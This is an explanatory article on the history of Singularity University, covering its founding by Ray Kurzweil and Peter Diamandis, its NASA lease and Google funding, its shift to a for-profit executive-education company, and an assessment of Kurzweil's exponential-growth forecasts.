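# Singularity University: Ray Kurzweil's Part in Its Founding, and What It Became

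## Who founded Singularity University, and why?

Singularity University is an American organisation that teaches executives, officials and entrepreneurs about fast-improving technologies. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded it in 2008. It opened in June 2009 as a non-profit summer school on the grounds of NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, with Google among its first donors. It is now a company that sells short courses to executives. Despite the name, it is not accredited and grants no degrees.

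### Kurzweil, Diamandis and the idea in the name

Kurzweil came to forecasting from engineering. Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009) credits him with inventing the flatbed scanner, software that recognises printed characters, a machine that reads text aloud and a keyboard that convincingly imitates a grand piano. In the 1970s he began to model how quickly technologies such as processors and memory improve, because he had noticed that most inventions fail through bad timing. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) compared inventing to surfing, where you have to catch the wave at the right moment. By the time he wrote that book, he had extended the models into something like a theory of history.

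The Singularity is Kurzweil's name for a future period in which technology advances so quickly, and affects people so deeply, that human life changes permanently. Machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and merges with it, until no distinction remains between person and machine. Kurzweil expected computers to reach human intelligence by 2029 and people to be able to upload their minds by 2045.

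Kurzweil thinks the law of accelerating returns drives all this. Technology continues biological evolution, he argues, and like evolution it inherently speeds up. Information technologies improve exponentially, which means they multiply by a constant in each period, whereas a linear process would only add a constant. Kurzweil gives the example of a lake owner who sees lily pads on less than one per cent of the water and decides it is safe to go on holiday. The pads double every few days, and after seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, the owner comes home to a covered lake and dead fish. No single device can keep improving like that forever, but the law does not depend on one doing so. Kurzweil (2009), in *A university for the coming singularity*, pointed out that when engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, transistors took over, then integrated circuits, and computing as a whole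 kept growing.

Kurzweil holds that people, including experts, project the future in a straight line from the recent past. If he is right, most of the people who run companies and governments are planning for the wrong future, and the idea of a school to teach them follows fairly naturally.

Diamandis had trained as a physician and made his name in private spaceflight. He chaired the X Prize Foundation, which offers multimillion-dollar prizes for technological breakthroughs, and Kurzweil was one of its trustees. Singularity University was modelled on the summer programme of the International Space University, which Diamandis had launched in 1987 with his friends Bob Richards and Todd Hawley. That programme is a crash course in everything to do with space, for students from many disciplines.

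### From the book to the founding meeting

Diamandis, not Kurzweil, had the idea for the school. According to Popular Science, Diamandis read *The Singularity Is Near*, wanted to spread its message and passed it on to Richards, who was equally enthusiastic. They first considered working Kurzweil's ideas into the International Space University, but then decided, Richards said, that "the canvas of Ray's ideas was large enough" for a university of its own. According to Singularity University's help page *Who founded Singularity?*, Diamandis pitched the idea to Kurzweil over dinner and recalled that Kurzweil "got it right away".

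The date of that pitch is uncertain. Popular Science put it in late 2007, but Unreasonable Group's *Singularity University*, a short profile of the school, gives April 2007. The Associated Press story in eSchool News, *Singularity U. wants to harness tech's power* (2009), says the two men began discussing the concept two years before the launch, which also points to early 2007. Both dates could be right if the men discussed the idea informally in the spring and it became a firm proposal in the autumn. A 2009 FAQ from the school, quoted in Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, dated an exploratory meeting to November 2007.

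By the middle of 2008 the founders had hired two "architects" for the school, who worked with Diamandis to organise a founding conference. It took place on Saturday 20 September 2008 at NASA Ames, about a mile from Google's headquarters. The technology writer Nicholas Carr, who found the event comic, published the guest list on his blog, Rough Type. The speakers included Diamandis, Kurzweil, Google's co-founder Larry Page and Pete Worden, the director of the Ames centre. Aubrey de Grey of the Methuselah Foundation, who campaigns for research to reverse ageing, also spoke, as did Dharmendra Modha of IBM's cognitive computing group, Rick Sanford of Cisco, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle and Larry Smarr, who directed a Californian telecommunications institute. Two other speakers, Bruce Klein and Susan Fonseca-Klein, whom Carr described as artificial intelligence impresarios, later worked on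 the school's staff. The few dozen people in the audience included Philip Rosedale of the virtual world Second Life, Barney Pell of the search company Powerset and Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*.

The organisers asked everyone to keep the meeting and the school confidential until the public announcement. Modha wrote a brief, warm post about the day on his website. The post soon disappeared, but somebody had already copied it.

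Diamandis read out the school's mission, which was to "assemble, educate and inspire a cadre of leaders" who would understand and help develop exponentially advancing technologies, such as biotechnology, nanotechnology and information technology. The school would also guide those technologies "to the best benefit of humanity and its environment". The founders used the day to recruit sponsors and settle the outline of the summer course.

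The founders' reasons were similar but not identical. Kurzweil wanted influential people in key industries to grasp how fast things were changing. Diamandis shared that worry about business leaders, telling Gibson (2009) in *The School of Future Knocks* that they get absorbed in the day-to-day and miss the technologies about to hit them, as buggy makers missed the car. He was also impatient with academic specialisation, and rolled his eyes at graduate students who spend years on one ion channel in one neuron. Richards said the aim was to turn virtuosos into generalists. The founders kept the name even though, according to Richards, they knew it was risky and that people might come to see the place as "the Church of Ray".

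### Larry Page's condition

According to Kurzweil, the founders originally planned to bring together leaders in the exponentially growing information technologies, as teachers and as students, to study the technologies and their application. At the founding meeting, Page made what Kurzweil called "an impassioned speech", saying that the school should devote itself to some of the major challenges facing humanity, and that Google would back it if it did. The founders agreed, and gave the last third of the nine-week summer session to a group project on a major challenge, such as using the internet to bring health information to poor rural areas.

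Kurzweil is the only source for this story, which he told on stage while thanking Google for its support. Page did not respond when the New York Times asked to interview him for *Merely Human?* (2010), an article on the Singularity movement.

The wording of the mission partly supports Kurzweil's account. SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), which carried the launch announcement five months after the September meeting, keeps the cadre of leaders and the exponentially advancing technologies but adds "in order to address humanity's grand challenges". Large problems had become the reason for studying the technologies, whereas in September the benefit of humanity had been a direction in which to steer them. Page may not deserve all the credit for this change. Diamandis ran a foundation that sets prizes for hard problems and probably needed little persuading,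 though Page could back the suggestion with money.

Google's own explanations were milder. Chris DiBona, who managed its open source programmes, said the technologies could address the world's grand challenges. A spokesman, Andy Pederson, told a local reporter that the school was nearby and that its mission fitted Google's. He said Google people "like space and technology and pushing the boundaries".

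### The launch and the first money

Kurzweil announced the school on 3 February 2009 at TED, an annual conference on technology, entertainment and design, in Long Beach, California. Gelles (2009) reported in the Financial Times that Kurzweil would be chancellor and Diamandis vice-chancellor. Kurzweil told the audience that he and Diamandis had founded the university and that it was "backed by NASA and Google".

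Google gave money and became the school's first "Corporate Founder", a title for companies that paid to help start it. Reports from that week differ on the sum. The Associated Press wrote that Google had already contributed more than $1 million. The Guardian gave the same figure, apparently from Diamandis, in a report that the Mail & Guardian reprinted as *School unites Google, Nasa and a plan for immortality* (2009). *NASA Ames helps Singularity University get off the ground*, the local report with Pederson's remarks, gave $250,000.

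The smaller figure is probably right. IEEE Spectrum's *California Dreamin'* gave $250,000 as the minimum for a Corporate Founder. The next Corporate Founder, the venture capital firm ePlanet Ventures, paid exactly that shortly before the school opened, according to the announcement in SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches Inaugural Summer Program at Moffett Field* (2009). In June 2010 the New York Times put Google's donations at "more than $250,000", which would be an odd way to describe a sum above a million. No reporter explained the gap, but perhaps the million included pledges, or gifts from people at Google rather than the company.

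ePlanet also got a seat on the board of trustees for one of its partners in return for its $250,000. The partner would advise and lecture on the finance and entrepreneurship track. Three Corporate Founder places were still open.

Individuals may well have given more than Google did. The school used the title "associate founder" for people who contributed money, time and useful connections, and Diamandis named twelve of them in HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009). Pell, who had sat in the audience at the founding meeting, was one. Four others (or, in one case, a couple) appear in the local report as having given $100,000 or more:

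- David Rose, the chief executive of Angelsoft and managing partner of Rose Tech Ventures
- Reese Jones, the founder of Netopia
- Sonia Arrison, a senior fellow at the Pacific Research Institute
- Keith Kleiner, a former manager of hardware operations at Google, with his wife Mariela

If all twelve gave at that level, they contributed at least $1.2 million in total, nearly five times Google's likely gift. *Merely Human?* describes donations of $100,000 each from some of Google's earliest employees, so part of this money came indirectly from Google. Diamandis also gave his own money, according to Gibson, who did not say how much.

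### What "backed by NASA" meant

NASA supported the school differently, by renting it buildings. NASA (2009) announced an Enhanced Use Lease, a contract that lets outside organisations rent property the agency does not fully need. The two had agreed in principle in September 2008, the month of the founding meeting. The lease made Singularity University a tenant of NASA, not a grant recipient. The location was still useful because Google, Yahoo, Intel and Cisco were nearby, and the founders could expect to find guest lecturers and donors there.

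Much of the coverage made the relationship sound bigger than it was. IEEE Spectrum's columnist wrote that Google and NASA were "bankrolling" the school, and an archived version of the Wikipedia article lists NASA first among the school's "corporate founding partners and sponsors". Early on launch day, Cowing (2009) complained in *Singularity University*, a post on the independent site NASA Watch, that he could find no mention of the school on the agency's websites, while news outlets around the world were reporting NASA's involvement. NASA's release reached him at about one in the afternoon, some four hours after the school's.

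In that release, NASA listed Worden, the director of Ames, among the founders of Singularity University, and the school did the same in its announcement. Pae's *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems*, in the Los Angeles Times, also named Worden alongside Diamandis and Kurzweil as the people behind the school. NASA later added a clarification to "eliminate confusion", explaining that Worden had hosted the founding conference and that he and other Ames staff had, on NASA's behalf, given the founders input and encouraged the scientific discussions. Beyond that, neither he nor any other NASA employee took part in running the school, and no Ames employee had a personal or financial interest in it. Staff could lecture there or enrol as students, as they could at other educational institutions.

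NASA did not explain why the confusion mattered, but a federal official who founds a private school and also directs the centre that leases it buildings is, in effect, on both sides of the lease. The clarification removed Worden from the school's side. The two institutions remained on good terms. Worden spoke at the opening ceremony, and Stephanie Langhoff, the chief scientist at Ames, signed up as a faculty adviser. NASA's support thus consisted of a lease, a meeting room, some advice and much public goodwill. The agency announced no funding for the school and claimed no say in what it taught.

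Apart from Worden, the launch announcement names four founders: Kurzweil, Diamandis, Richards and Michael Simpson, the president of the International Space University. Richards and Simpson became trustees of the new school, but Kurzweil did not mention either of them at TED, and the company today names only Diamandis and Kurzweil as founders. It is less clear who the associate founders were. Wikipedia calls Rob Nail, who became chief executive in 2011, an associate founder, but he is not among the twelve people Diamandis thanked in 2009.

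## What did it teach, and how did a summer school become a company?

The nine-week summer course, called the Graduate Studies Program (GSP), began on 29 June 2009. More than 1,200 people from over 60 countries applied for the 40 places, according to the announcement in SpaceRef. *Merely Human?* gives 1,600 applicants for 2009 and 1,200 for 2010, possibly with the years swapped. The class had 26 men and 14 women from 13 countries, aged 22 to 47.

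### The first summer

Applicants had to show expertise in one of ten fields, or tracks. Policy, law and ethics had the most students, with seven, followed by networks and computing systems with six. Future studies and forecasting had five, as did finance and entrepreneurship. Medicine, neuroscience and human enhancement, a single track, had four. Biotechnology, AI and robotics, and space and physical sciences had three each, and nanotechnology and energy had two each. The group was mixed for a school about technology, since 17 of the 40 students came in under forecasting, finance or policy rather than as scientists or engineers.

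Students spent the first three weeks attending lectures in all ten fields, some given by visitors such as Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet. Under the launch plan described in Digital Trends' *From Google and NASA, Singularity U*, they would spend the next three weeks on one of those fields. They instead chose from four subjects, according to eSchool News' *At Singularity U, tech is seen as savior*, probably because ten separate courses would have left some teachers with two students. They spent the last three weeks on the group projects that Larry Page had asked for. Students who finished received a certificate, and the school was trying to persuade some universities to count the coursework towards their own degrees.

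A project had to meet only two requirements: it had to tackle a major global problem, and it had to be capable of making life better for a billion people within ten years. The second requirement applied from the first class, although it is sometimes thought to have been added later. Some of the faculty admitted to eSchool News that it sounded lofty.

On 27 August the students, in four teams, presented their projects to staff and potential investors. One team wanted $10 million to build cheap houses with a giant 3D printer. Another had an iPhone application for renting out your car. The eSchool News reporter thought the school was more like an incubator for new companies than a graduate school. No one proposed making the school itself a business until three years later.

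The course grew to ten weeks and 80 students in 2010, although the executive director, Salim Ismail, had hoped for 100 or 120. In *Singularity University summer GSP now free (for those who get in.)*, Brad Templeton, who chaired computing and networking at the school, described the later version as five weeks of lectures on a dozen fields, followed by five weeks of team projects. The projects now took up half the summer instead of a third, and the weeks of specialised study had gone. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the students came from North America.

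### Courses for executives

The 40 students in 2009 paid $25,000 each, or $1 million altogether. Donors had given another $2 million, according to eSchool News, including $250,000 from Google.

The founders wanted to make the summer course cheaper. Diamandis said that monthly sessions for executives, starting in November 2009, would pay for scholarships. The original plan was to offer three-day sessions for chief executives and ten-day sessions for middle managers. By the spring of 2010 the school was selling a single nine-day Executive Program for $15,000.

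*Merely Human?* describes that spring's course, which drew 30 to 40 people, almost all of them men. The day began at dawn with group exercise, and teaching ran until about nine in the evening, followed by wine, popcorn and philosophy until midnight or later. The course included lectures, company tours, group activities, a test drive of Tesla's electric sports car and a genetic test. Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, visited through a remote-controlled robot with a screen for a head. Most of the executives were more interested in their next business venture or investment than in living forever. Robin Tedder, an investor and vineyard owner, thought the course was very good value and said its main benefit was the networking.

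In 2010, an executive paid $15,000 for a nine-day program, or about $1,667 a day. A GSP student paying the full $25,000 for ten weeks paid about $357 a day and needed housing for the whole summer. An executive program with 30 to 40 participants brought in between $450,000 and $600,000, so a school short of money would understandably want to run more of them.

### The change to a for-profit company

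Rob Nail was one of the first executives to take the course. He had sold his laboratory robotics company, Velocity 11, and considered himself retired. He told High in an interview (*Rob Nail, Chief Executive Officer of Singularity University*) that he afterwards pitched Diamandis an online version of the teaching, an accelerator for start-ups and a fund to invest in projects that came out of the courses. Diamandis told him to slow down, because they had only just started, but invited him to help. Nail became chief executive in late 2011.

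In 2012 the school decided to give up its non-profit status. A new for-profit company, Singularity Education Group, was formed in 2013 and took over "Singularity University" as its trading name. The company dates the conversion to 2012, while the Center for Public Integrity's *Tech super PAC startups could tap billions* called it recent in May 2014. Most likely, the school made the decision in 2012 and took a year or so to carry it out.

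The reasons were probably financial. A non-profit can charge fees and accept gifts, but it has no shares to sell, so nobody can invest in it and expect a return. Nail's accelerator and fund both needed capital. In 2010, Diamandis was already considering a venture capital fund to turn students' ideas into big businesses.

Higher Ed Dive reported that while the school was drawing up the plans, it acquired the power to demand part ownership of software that students developed. It could also stop alumni from turning a project into a start-up if they were not in good standing or if the start-up conflicted with the school's mission. Some faculty thought this control would help the school keep up with technology. Others thought it would stifle the exchange of knowledge that the school existed to promote.

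### Benefit corporation or B Corp?

Singularity Education Group is a benefit corporation under California law. People often confuse this status with "B Corp" status, and the company has added to the confusion. In 2018 it called itself "a certified B (benefit) Corporation", and on its help pages Singularity University uses the phrase "for-profit certified California Benefit Corporation".

A benefit corporation is a legal form that a company adopts by saying so in its founding documents. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 14610* requires a Californian benefit corporation to have the purpose of creating general public benefit, as well as its ordinary business purpose. Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 14630* requires it to send its shareholders a yearly report on how far it achieved this. Directors must consider workers, suppliers and the environment as well as shareholders.

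"B Corp" is a private certificate from B Lab, a non-profit that also invented the benefit corporation and campaigned for the laws that created it. A company must score at least 80 points on B Lab's assessment of its social and environmental performance to earn the certificate, and must recertify every three years. B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023) explains that benefit corporations have no such performance standard. They choose a third-party standard for their own yearly report, which nobody has to audit.

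Calling the company "certified" is therefore an overstatement if it has only the legal form. That form allows directors to put the mission ahead of profit without breaching their duty to shareholders, but it doesn't require them to run any particular programme, such as a summer school that loses money.

### Google's grant and the end of the GSP

In January 2015 Singularity University (2015) announced that Google would give $1.5 million a year for two years to the GSP, by then renamed the Global Solutions Program. Many participants already won sponsored places through the school's Global Impact Competitions, and Google's money made the remaining places free.

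The grant covered about half the cost of the course, which implies a total of about $3 million a year. With 80 participants, that is about $37,500 each, 50% more than the old fee. Participants no longer paid anything, so the company had to cover the other $1.5 million with money from competition sponsors or its own revenue.

The company suspended the GSP in 2017 and dismissed 14 of its roughly 170 staff. In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Singularity University had lost Google's funding, and it linked the dismissals to that loss.

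Nail (2018) disputed this two days later in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*. He wrote that the company had decided to postpone and redesign the GSP months before Google made its decision, so the funding Google "reduced" was for a course that was not about to run. He added that Google had reaffirmed its support for another of the company's start-up initiatives and was open to reconsidering the GSP at its relaunch. He said the 14 employees lost their jobs because the postponement left them with nothing to work on.

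In both accounts, the course stopped, Google cut its money for it and 14 people left, but the order of events differs. Nail was in a position to know, though he also had new investors to reassure. His order is plausible, because the 2015 agreement promised money for only two years, and a sponsor has little reason to renew a grant for a course that is on hold. But if he is right, the company shelved its flagship course while Google was still paying for half of it, perhaps because of the cost of the other half.

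### New investors and another round of cuts

On 15 February 2018, the day the Bloomberg Businessweek article appeared online, the company announced that it had raised $32 million. This was a Series B, typically the second large sale of shares to outside investors. The investment firm WestRiver Group and the aircraft maker Boeing led the round. Silicon Valley Bank, the Chinese tutoring company TAL Education Group and two smaller investors, Mukita and PeopleFund, also took part.

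At the GSP's implied cost, $32 million would have paid for more than ten summers. Singularity University's *$32 Million in Series B Funding, with WestRiver Group and Boeing* (2018) lists what the investors planned to fund instead: online courses, paid memberships, international chapters, media partnerships and a new venture to support start-ups. The GSP is not on the list, although Nail wrote that same week that its redevelopment was making solid progress.

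The investment also changed the board. Erik Anderson, WestRiver's founder, replaced Diamandis as chairman. Diamandis kept a seat and took the title of executive founder, and a Boeing vice-president joined.

The company remained unstable after the new money came in. In November 2019 Anderson told the faculty by email that Nail was leaving after eight years and that the company would cut more jobs. A person familiar with the plans put the number at about 60, according to the Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* (2019). If the company still had about 170 staff, that was more than a third of them. Many of those affected heard the news while working at a company summit in Athens. The company also left NASA Ames that year, a decade after it opened there, and moved its headquarters to nearby Santa Clara.

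Steve Leonard was chief executive by June 2021, when Singularity University (2021) announced a new parent structure, Singularity Group. It would offer memberships, events and executive programmes, and would include a division for bringing technologies to market and two media sites. It sold one of the sites, Futurism, that summer. The announcement did not mention a relaunched GSP. Helping a billion people was still a goal, but it had become the mission of the whole company, with a five-year deadline that passed in June 2026.

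Aaron Vaccaro has run the company as president since 2023. He came from WestRiver, where he is still an operating partner. Singularity University's *Aaron Vaccaro* describes WestRiver as the lead investor since 2016. Singularity University's cheapest new products are online courses, launched at prices from $449 (Singularity University, 2025). Diamandis teaches the first, a 15-hour introduction to exponential thinking.

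### The course in 2026

The main product is still the Executive Program, now five days long. The company charged $15,900 for the cohort of 26–30 April 2026 and advertises the same price for 2–6 May 2027, with another cohort to follow in October. Participants meet at the Ameswell Hotel in Mountain View from 8 a.m. to 9 p.m. The fee includes meals but not a hotel room.

The headline price has barely moved since 2010, but the course has lost four days. Before inflation, the price per day has nearly doubled:

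| | Length | Fee | Price per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Program, 2010 | 9 days | $15,000 | $1,667 |
| Executive Program, 2026 | 5 days | $15,900 | $3,180 |

The groups are also larger. Singularity University's *The Singularity Executive Program* gives a limit of 120 people. A full cohort paying full price would bring in $1.908 million, over three times the most that the spring course of 2010 could have earned. Singularity University's *April 2026 Cohort* gives an average cohort size of 100, which would bring in $1.59 million at full price. The company probably earns less than this, because it offers group rates and has to pay for the hotel, meals and speakers. Still, two full cohorts would gross more in ten days of teaching than an entire GSP used to cost.

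Twenty-one per cent of participants come from finance, 18 per cent from consumer businesses, 16 per cent from manufacturing, and 13 per cent each from technology companies and governments. More than 70 per cent of attendees say their favourite part was meeting and working with the other participants, much as Tedder did in 2010.

The first day is about why exponential change matters. It starts with a session called "Intro to Exponentials", on how linear thinking misleads leaders, and includes introductions to AI and biotechnology. The next two days cover energy, transport, finance, mixed reality and the extension of human lifespan, and include a tour of the robotics laboratory at SRI International, a research institute. The last two days are meant for putting the ideas to use, but they also cover new materials, food and the geopolitics of technology.

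Most of the ten fields taught in 2009 survive in some form, but the balance has shifted toward AI. In 2009, AI and robotics was one of ten tracks and had three students. The latest programme includes an introduction to AI, a workshop in which participants build their own system, a session on using AI in teams, and a session on what AI will do to jobs, taught by Nail, the former chief executive.

Participants no longer spend weeks on a project for a billion people. On the last day, they attend a workshop called "The Monday Problem", where they work out how to use the week's ideas back at the office.

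## What did Kurzweil do there, and how far did it teach his ideas?

Early reports put Kurzweil in charge of the school. The Guardian, in an article reprinted by the Mail & Guardian, said he had been "appointed head". His title was chancellor, which may have misled people because American chancellors often run their campuses. Kurzweil's role was closer to that of a British chancellor, who presides at ceremonies and leaves the work to somebody else. He announced the school, lectured there, sat on its board and let it use his name and his book to promote itself.

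The founders hired other people to run the school. *Google and NASA Team Up to Save the World* (Halbur, 2009) listed Kurzweil among the faculty and reported that Salim Ismail, founder of Yahoo's innovation unit Brickhouse, would run it. According to the Aspen Institute's short biography *Neil Jacobstein*, Jacobstein was president for a time and co-chaired the AI and robotics track. Nail and then Leonard ran the company that followed. Singularity University lists its chairman, Erik Anderson, as chief executive since January 2023, with Vaccaro under him as president.

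At the launch, Kurzweil told the TED audience that all the intellectual property created and taught at the school would be available online. Within four years the school had acquired the power to claim part ownership of its students' software, the opposite of what he had announced. He may well have agreed to the change, but it suggests how little his promises bound the people running the school.

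In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Kurzweil attended board meetings but rarely spoke. Google had hired him full-time in December 2012 to work on machine learning and language, after Larry Page recruited him personally. From then on he worked for one of the school's sponsors while sitting on the school's board. Google had begun backing the school nearly four years before it hired him.

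His current role at the school is not entirely clear. In July 2026, his profile on Singularity University's website, *Ray Kurzweil*, still listed him as co-founder, chancellor and board member. The profile may be out of date, since it also calls him a director of engineering at Google, whereas Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, describes him as a Google researcher and "AI Visionary". He was not among the 17 speakers the school announced for its April 2026 Executive Program.

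### Thirty steps and thirty doublings

Kurzweil's influence is much easier to find in the teaching than in the management. His TED talk lasted about eight and a half minutes, and he spent more than six of them on growth curves before he mentioned the school. The school went on to teach more or less the same material under the name "exponential thinking".

He began with people on the savanna, who could predict an animal's path by projecting it in a straight line. He said that instinct is still hardwired, and that it fails for information technology. Thirty steps of one lead to 30, while thirty doublings, starting from one, lead to 2^30, or 1,073,741,824. The growth is easy to miss because so much of it comes late. After 20 doublings the total is only about a million, roughly a thousandth of the final figure, and the last doubling adds more than half a billion.

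Kurzweil used the Human Genome Project as a real example. Halfway through its 15-year plan, sceptics complained that the scientists had finished only one per cent of the work. At a constant rate, the rest would have taken more than 700 years. But the amount of sequenced DNA was doubling every year, so seven more years were enough to go from one per cent to past 100, and the project finished on time.

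Kurzweil had a longer record for computing. He showed 49 famous computers on a logarithmic graph, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. The line ran from the American census of 1890 to 2007 and covered a trillions-fold increase. He said the Great Depression had made "not a dent" in it.

The school still builds on this. Six of the 17 speakers for April 2026 list exponential thinking among their subjects. Singularity University's *Education for exponential times* opens with the claim that the next 100 years will hold 20,000 years of technological change, and adds that "Ray Kurzweil did the math". His sum assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If you count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, a century comes to 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress at the starting rate. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the assumption,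 and there is no agreed way to measure progress in years.

Singularity University defines a singularity more broadly than Kurzweil does. Asked how its name relates to his idea, the school answers "It's complicated". It counts any technological breakthrough, past or future, with consequences too large or complex to understand fully when it happens, which would probably include the printing press. Kurzweil means one particular future period. Executives can accept the school's definition without having an opinion on uploading minds, which presumably makes the courses easier to sell.

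So the school kept Kurzweil's idea of exponential growth but tied it less closely to the singularity he predicted. By 2018 its official purpose was "Be Exponential", and Danaylov (2018), in *On Singularity University and the Danger of Being Exponential*, complained that the school had made a religious fetish of the word "exponential".

### How two of the forecasts turned out

Kurzweil said at TED that solar energy was doubling every two years and was only eight doublings away from meeting all our energy needs. Eight doublings at two years each come to 16 years, or 2025. (That same week, the Mail & Guardian report gave his forecast for all renewable sources together as 20 years, or 2029.)

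The solar forecast was far off. In the first half of 2025, solar panels supplied about 9 per cent of the world's electricity. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use, so solar power met roughly 2 per cent of the total.

Kurzweil was nearly right about the speed, however. Solar generation grew from about 12 terawatt-hours in 2008 to about 2,100 in 2024, a 175-fold increase, or seven and a half doublings in 16 years. He got the starting point wrong. To be eight doublings from 100 per cent, solar had to supply 1/256 of the world's energy already, or about 0.4 per cent. Solar electricity in 2008 supplied closer to 0.01 per cent. The difference is about five doublings, so the forecast was ten years too early even if growth never slowed. Growth has also slowed somewhat, and at the recent rate of about 30 per cent a year, a doubling takes more than two and a half years.

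His forecast for computing is harder to assess. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected it to end around 2020, after which self-assembling three-dimensional molecular circuits would continue the growth. He said the computing power a dollar buys had risen a billion-fold since he was a student and would do so again in the next 25 years. A billion-fold increase is about 30 doublings, so he was forecasting one every ten months until 2034.

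Computing kept improving, but more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. The molecular circuits he expected have not arrived. Chipmakers still shrink silicon transistors, with growing difficulty, and get much of the remaining improvement from stacking chips, joining them together and designing them for AI. On Kurzweil's schedule, a dollar should have bought more than half a million times as much computing in 2025 as in 2009. Nvidia's top consumer graphics card of early 2025 did perhaps 20 or 30 times as much ordinary arithmetic per dollar as its early 2009 counterpart. The gain was several hundred-fold for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The world's total computing power has grown far faster than computing per dollar, largely because companies have spent far more on chips.

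Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that computers would reach human intelligence by 2029, has held up better. In 2009 some experts found it and other predictions of his outlandish, but in November 2026 the business magazine Fortune published *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) in a package called "Welcome to the Singularity". He may turn out to be roughly right about AI, even though the price of computing has fallen much more slowly than the curve that was supposed to produce it.

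### Why a doubling can stop

A past doubling rate does not by itself show that the doubling will continue, because growth that will later level off looks exponential in its early stages. A standard S-curve has the formula K / (1 + e^(−rt)), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and t is the time measured from the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is too small to matter, and the formula reduces to K × e^(rt), which is exponential growth. You can therefore estimate r quite accurately from early data, but learn almost nothing about when the curve will bend.

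Kurzweil would accept all of this. He told the TED audience that information technology moves through a series of S-curves, and under his law of accelerating returns, a new one takes over whenever an old one flattens. His argument therefore depends on each successor arriving in time. By his count, computing had gone through five underlying technologies by 2009, with four transitions between them. That record is encouraging but short, and it doesn't automatically apply to other fields. Solar power, for instance, faces a limit that no successor can remove, because nobody needs more than 100 per cent of their energy, and each new panel is worth less once the existing ones cover demand at noon.

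The genome example has a similar weakness, because people had to make those seven doublings happen. Faster sequencing machines arrived in the late 1990s, and competition from Celera, a private rival that entered in 1998, pushed the public project to speed up. If the machines had arrived late or funding had fallen short, having only one per cent of the genome sequenced halfway through the project would have been as bad as it looked.

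In the talk, Kurzweil raised the danger of over-fitting, where a curve matches past data but predicts nothing. He answered that he had been making predictions for about 30 years. This is a better argument than the graphs, because forecasts can fail. But then his case rests on his record, which includes the solar forecast. For an executive, the useful lesson is probably the modest one that slow early progress can hide fast growth. Whether a particular technology will keep doubling for another decade depends on engineering, money and demand in that field.

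### What the school taught about the dangers of AI

Kurzweil did not mention any danger from AI in the TED talk, but in 2011 he said the school's major theme was both using these technologies to address the world's problems and facing the new risks they create.

The first curriculum supports the first half of that statement better than the second. Policy, law and ethics was the largest track in 2009, so the school made room for the subject. But at TED, Kurzweil had presented it, along with energy, ecology and entrepreneurship, as an area where students would apply the core technologies. No track was devoted to the risks of advanced AI. The problems in Pae's launch report were poverty, hunger and pandemics, which the founders hoped technology would solve.

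Executives now hear more about what can go wrong. Singularity University published its list of speakers for April 2026 alongside a sample agenda from an earlier cohort. The agenda includes a session on ethics and the future of governance, an exercise called "Ethics Negotiation", a workshop on building inclusive automated decision systems, and an overview of AI policy by Nestor Maslej. Four of the 17 speakers for April list ethics among their subjects. One is Alix Rübsaam, a philosopher who works on algorithmic bias and is the school's vice-president of research.

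Most of this is about fairness, regulation and responsible use at work. None of the session titles refers to the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, although a speaker could bring it up. Nell Watson, another April speaker, comes closest to the subject. She co-wrote *Safer Agentic AI*, a 2026 book on systems that act on their own, and created a scheme that classifies AI malfunctions by analogy with mental illness.

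Kurzweil still talks mainly about merging with AI. Fortune printed his view under the questions of whether we can merge our brains with AI and whether we should. Kurzweil said that AI "did not come from Mars". He argued that people made it and that it is a way of "expanding who we are". If you see AI as an extension of humanity, you have less reason to fear it as a rival, but this doesn't address what happens if the systems behave badly before any merger. The magazine ran his view next to a passage from an article by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who worries that after too many changes, the person who remains may not be you.

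Kurzweil is also helping to develop technology to merge humans with AI, as an adviser to Subsense since September 2026. The start-up plans to send nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with a magnetic cap. Oreskovic reports that it is still experimenting on mice. Kurzweil said at the announcement that smartphones and other external devices slow our access to AI.

### The other Singularity organisation

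People who wanted to study how advanced AI might go wrong could turn to the Singularity Institute, a separate non-profit that many confused with the school. It was founded in 2000 to investigate the science and ethics of self-improving AI.

Kurzweil was involved in both. In 2006 he helped start the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, which first met at Stanford University. In December 2012, Singularity University announced him and the investor Peter Thiel as the Summit's founders, though the Institute's researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also helped start it. Kurzweil spoke at all seven Summits up to 2012. Diamandis and Modha spoke at the 2008 Summit in San Jose, the same year as the school's founding meeting, and Pell, Jacobstein, de Grey, Templeton and Arrison each spoke at other Summits. People understandably confuse the two organizations, which involved many of the same people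 and had the same unusual word in their names.

The two organisations settled it with the sale of the Summit to the school, which the school announced on 6 December 2012. Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, said the money would help expand its technical research, for which it was looking to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. In the Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he called this the biggest shift in its operations since the Summit began. The Institute had spent 12 years mostly building a movement and would now concentrate on research.

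The Institute also agreed to give up its name. On 30 January 2013, after what it described as much discussion and market research, it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It said it wanted to avoid "brand confusion" with the school (MIRI, 2013).

*The Singularity Wars*, a LessWrong post, described the deal as a sensible end to what could have been a stupid squabble. According to the post, the school had bought the whole "Singularity" brand along with the conference. Its graduates were already saying "I was at Singularity last week", as one might speak of Harvard. Yudkowsky called what the school did "technoyay". One man who had just heard about the sale mistook the Institute for the buyer and wrote to it to try to interest it in his product.

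## Is it a university, a business or a promotional venture?

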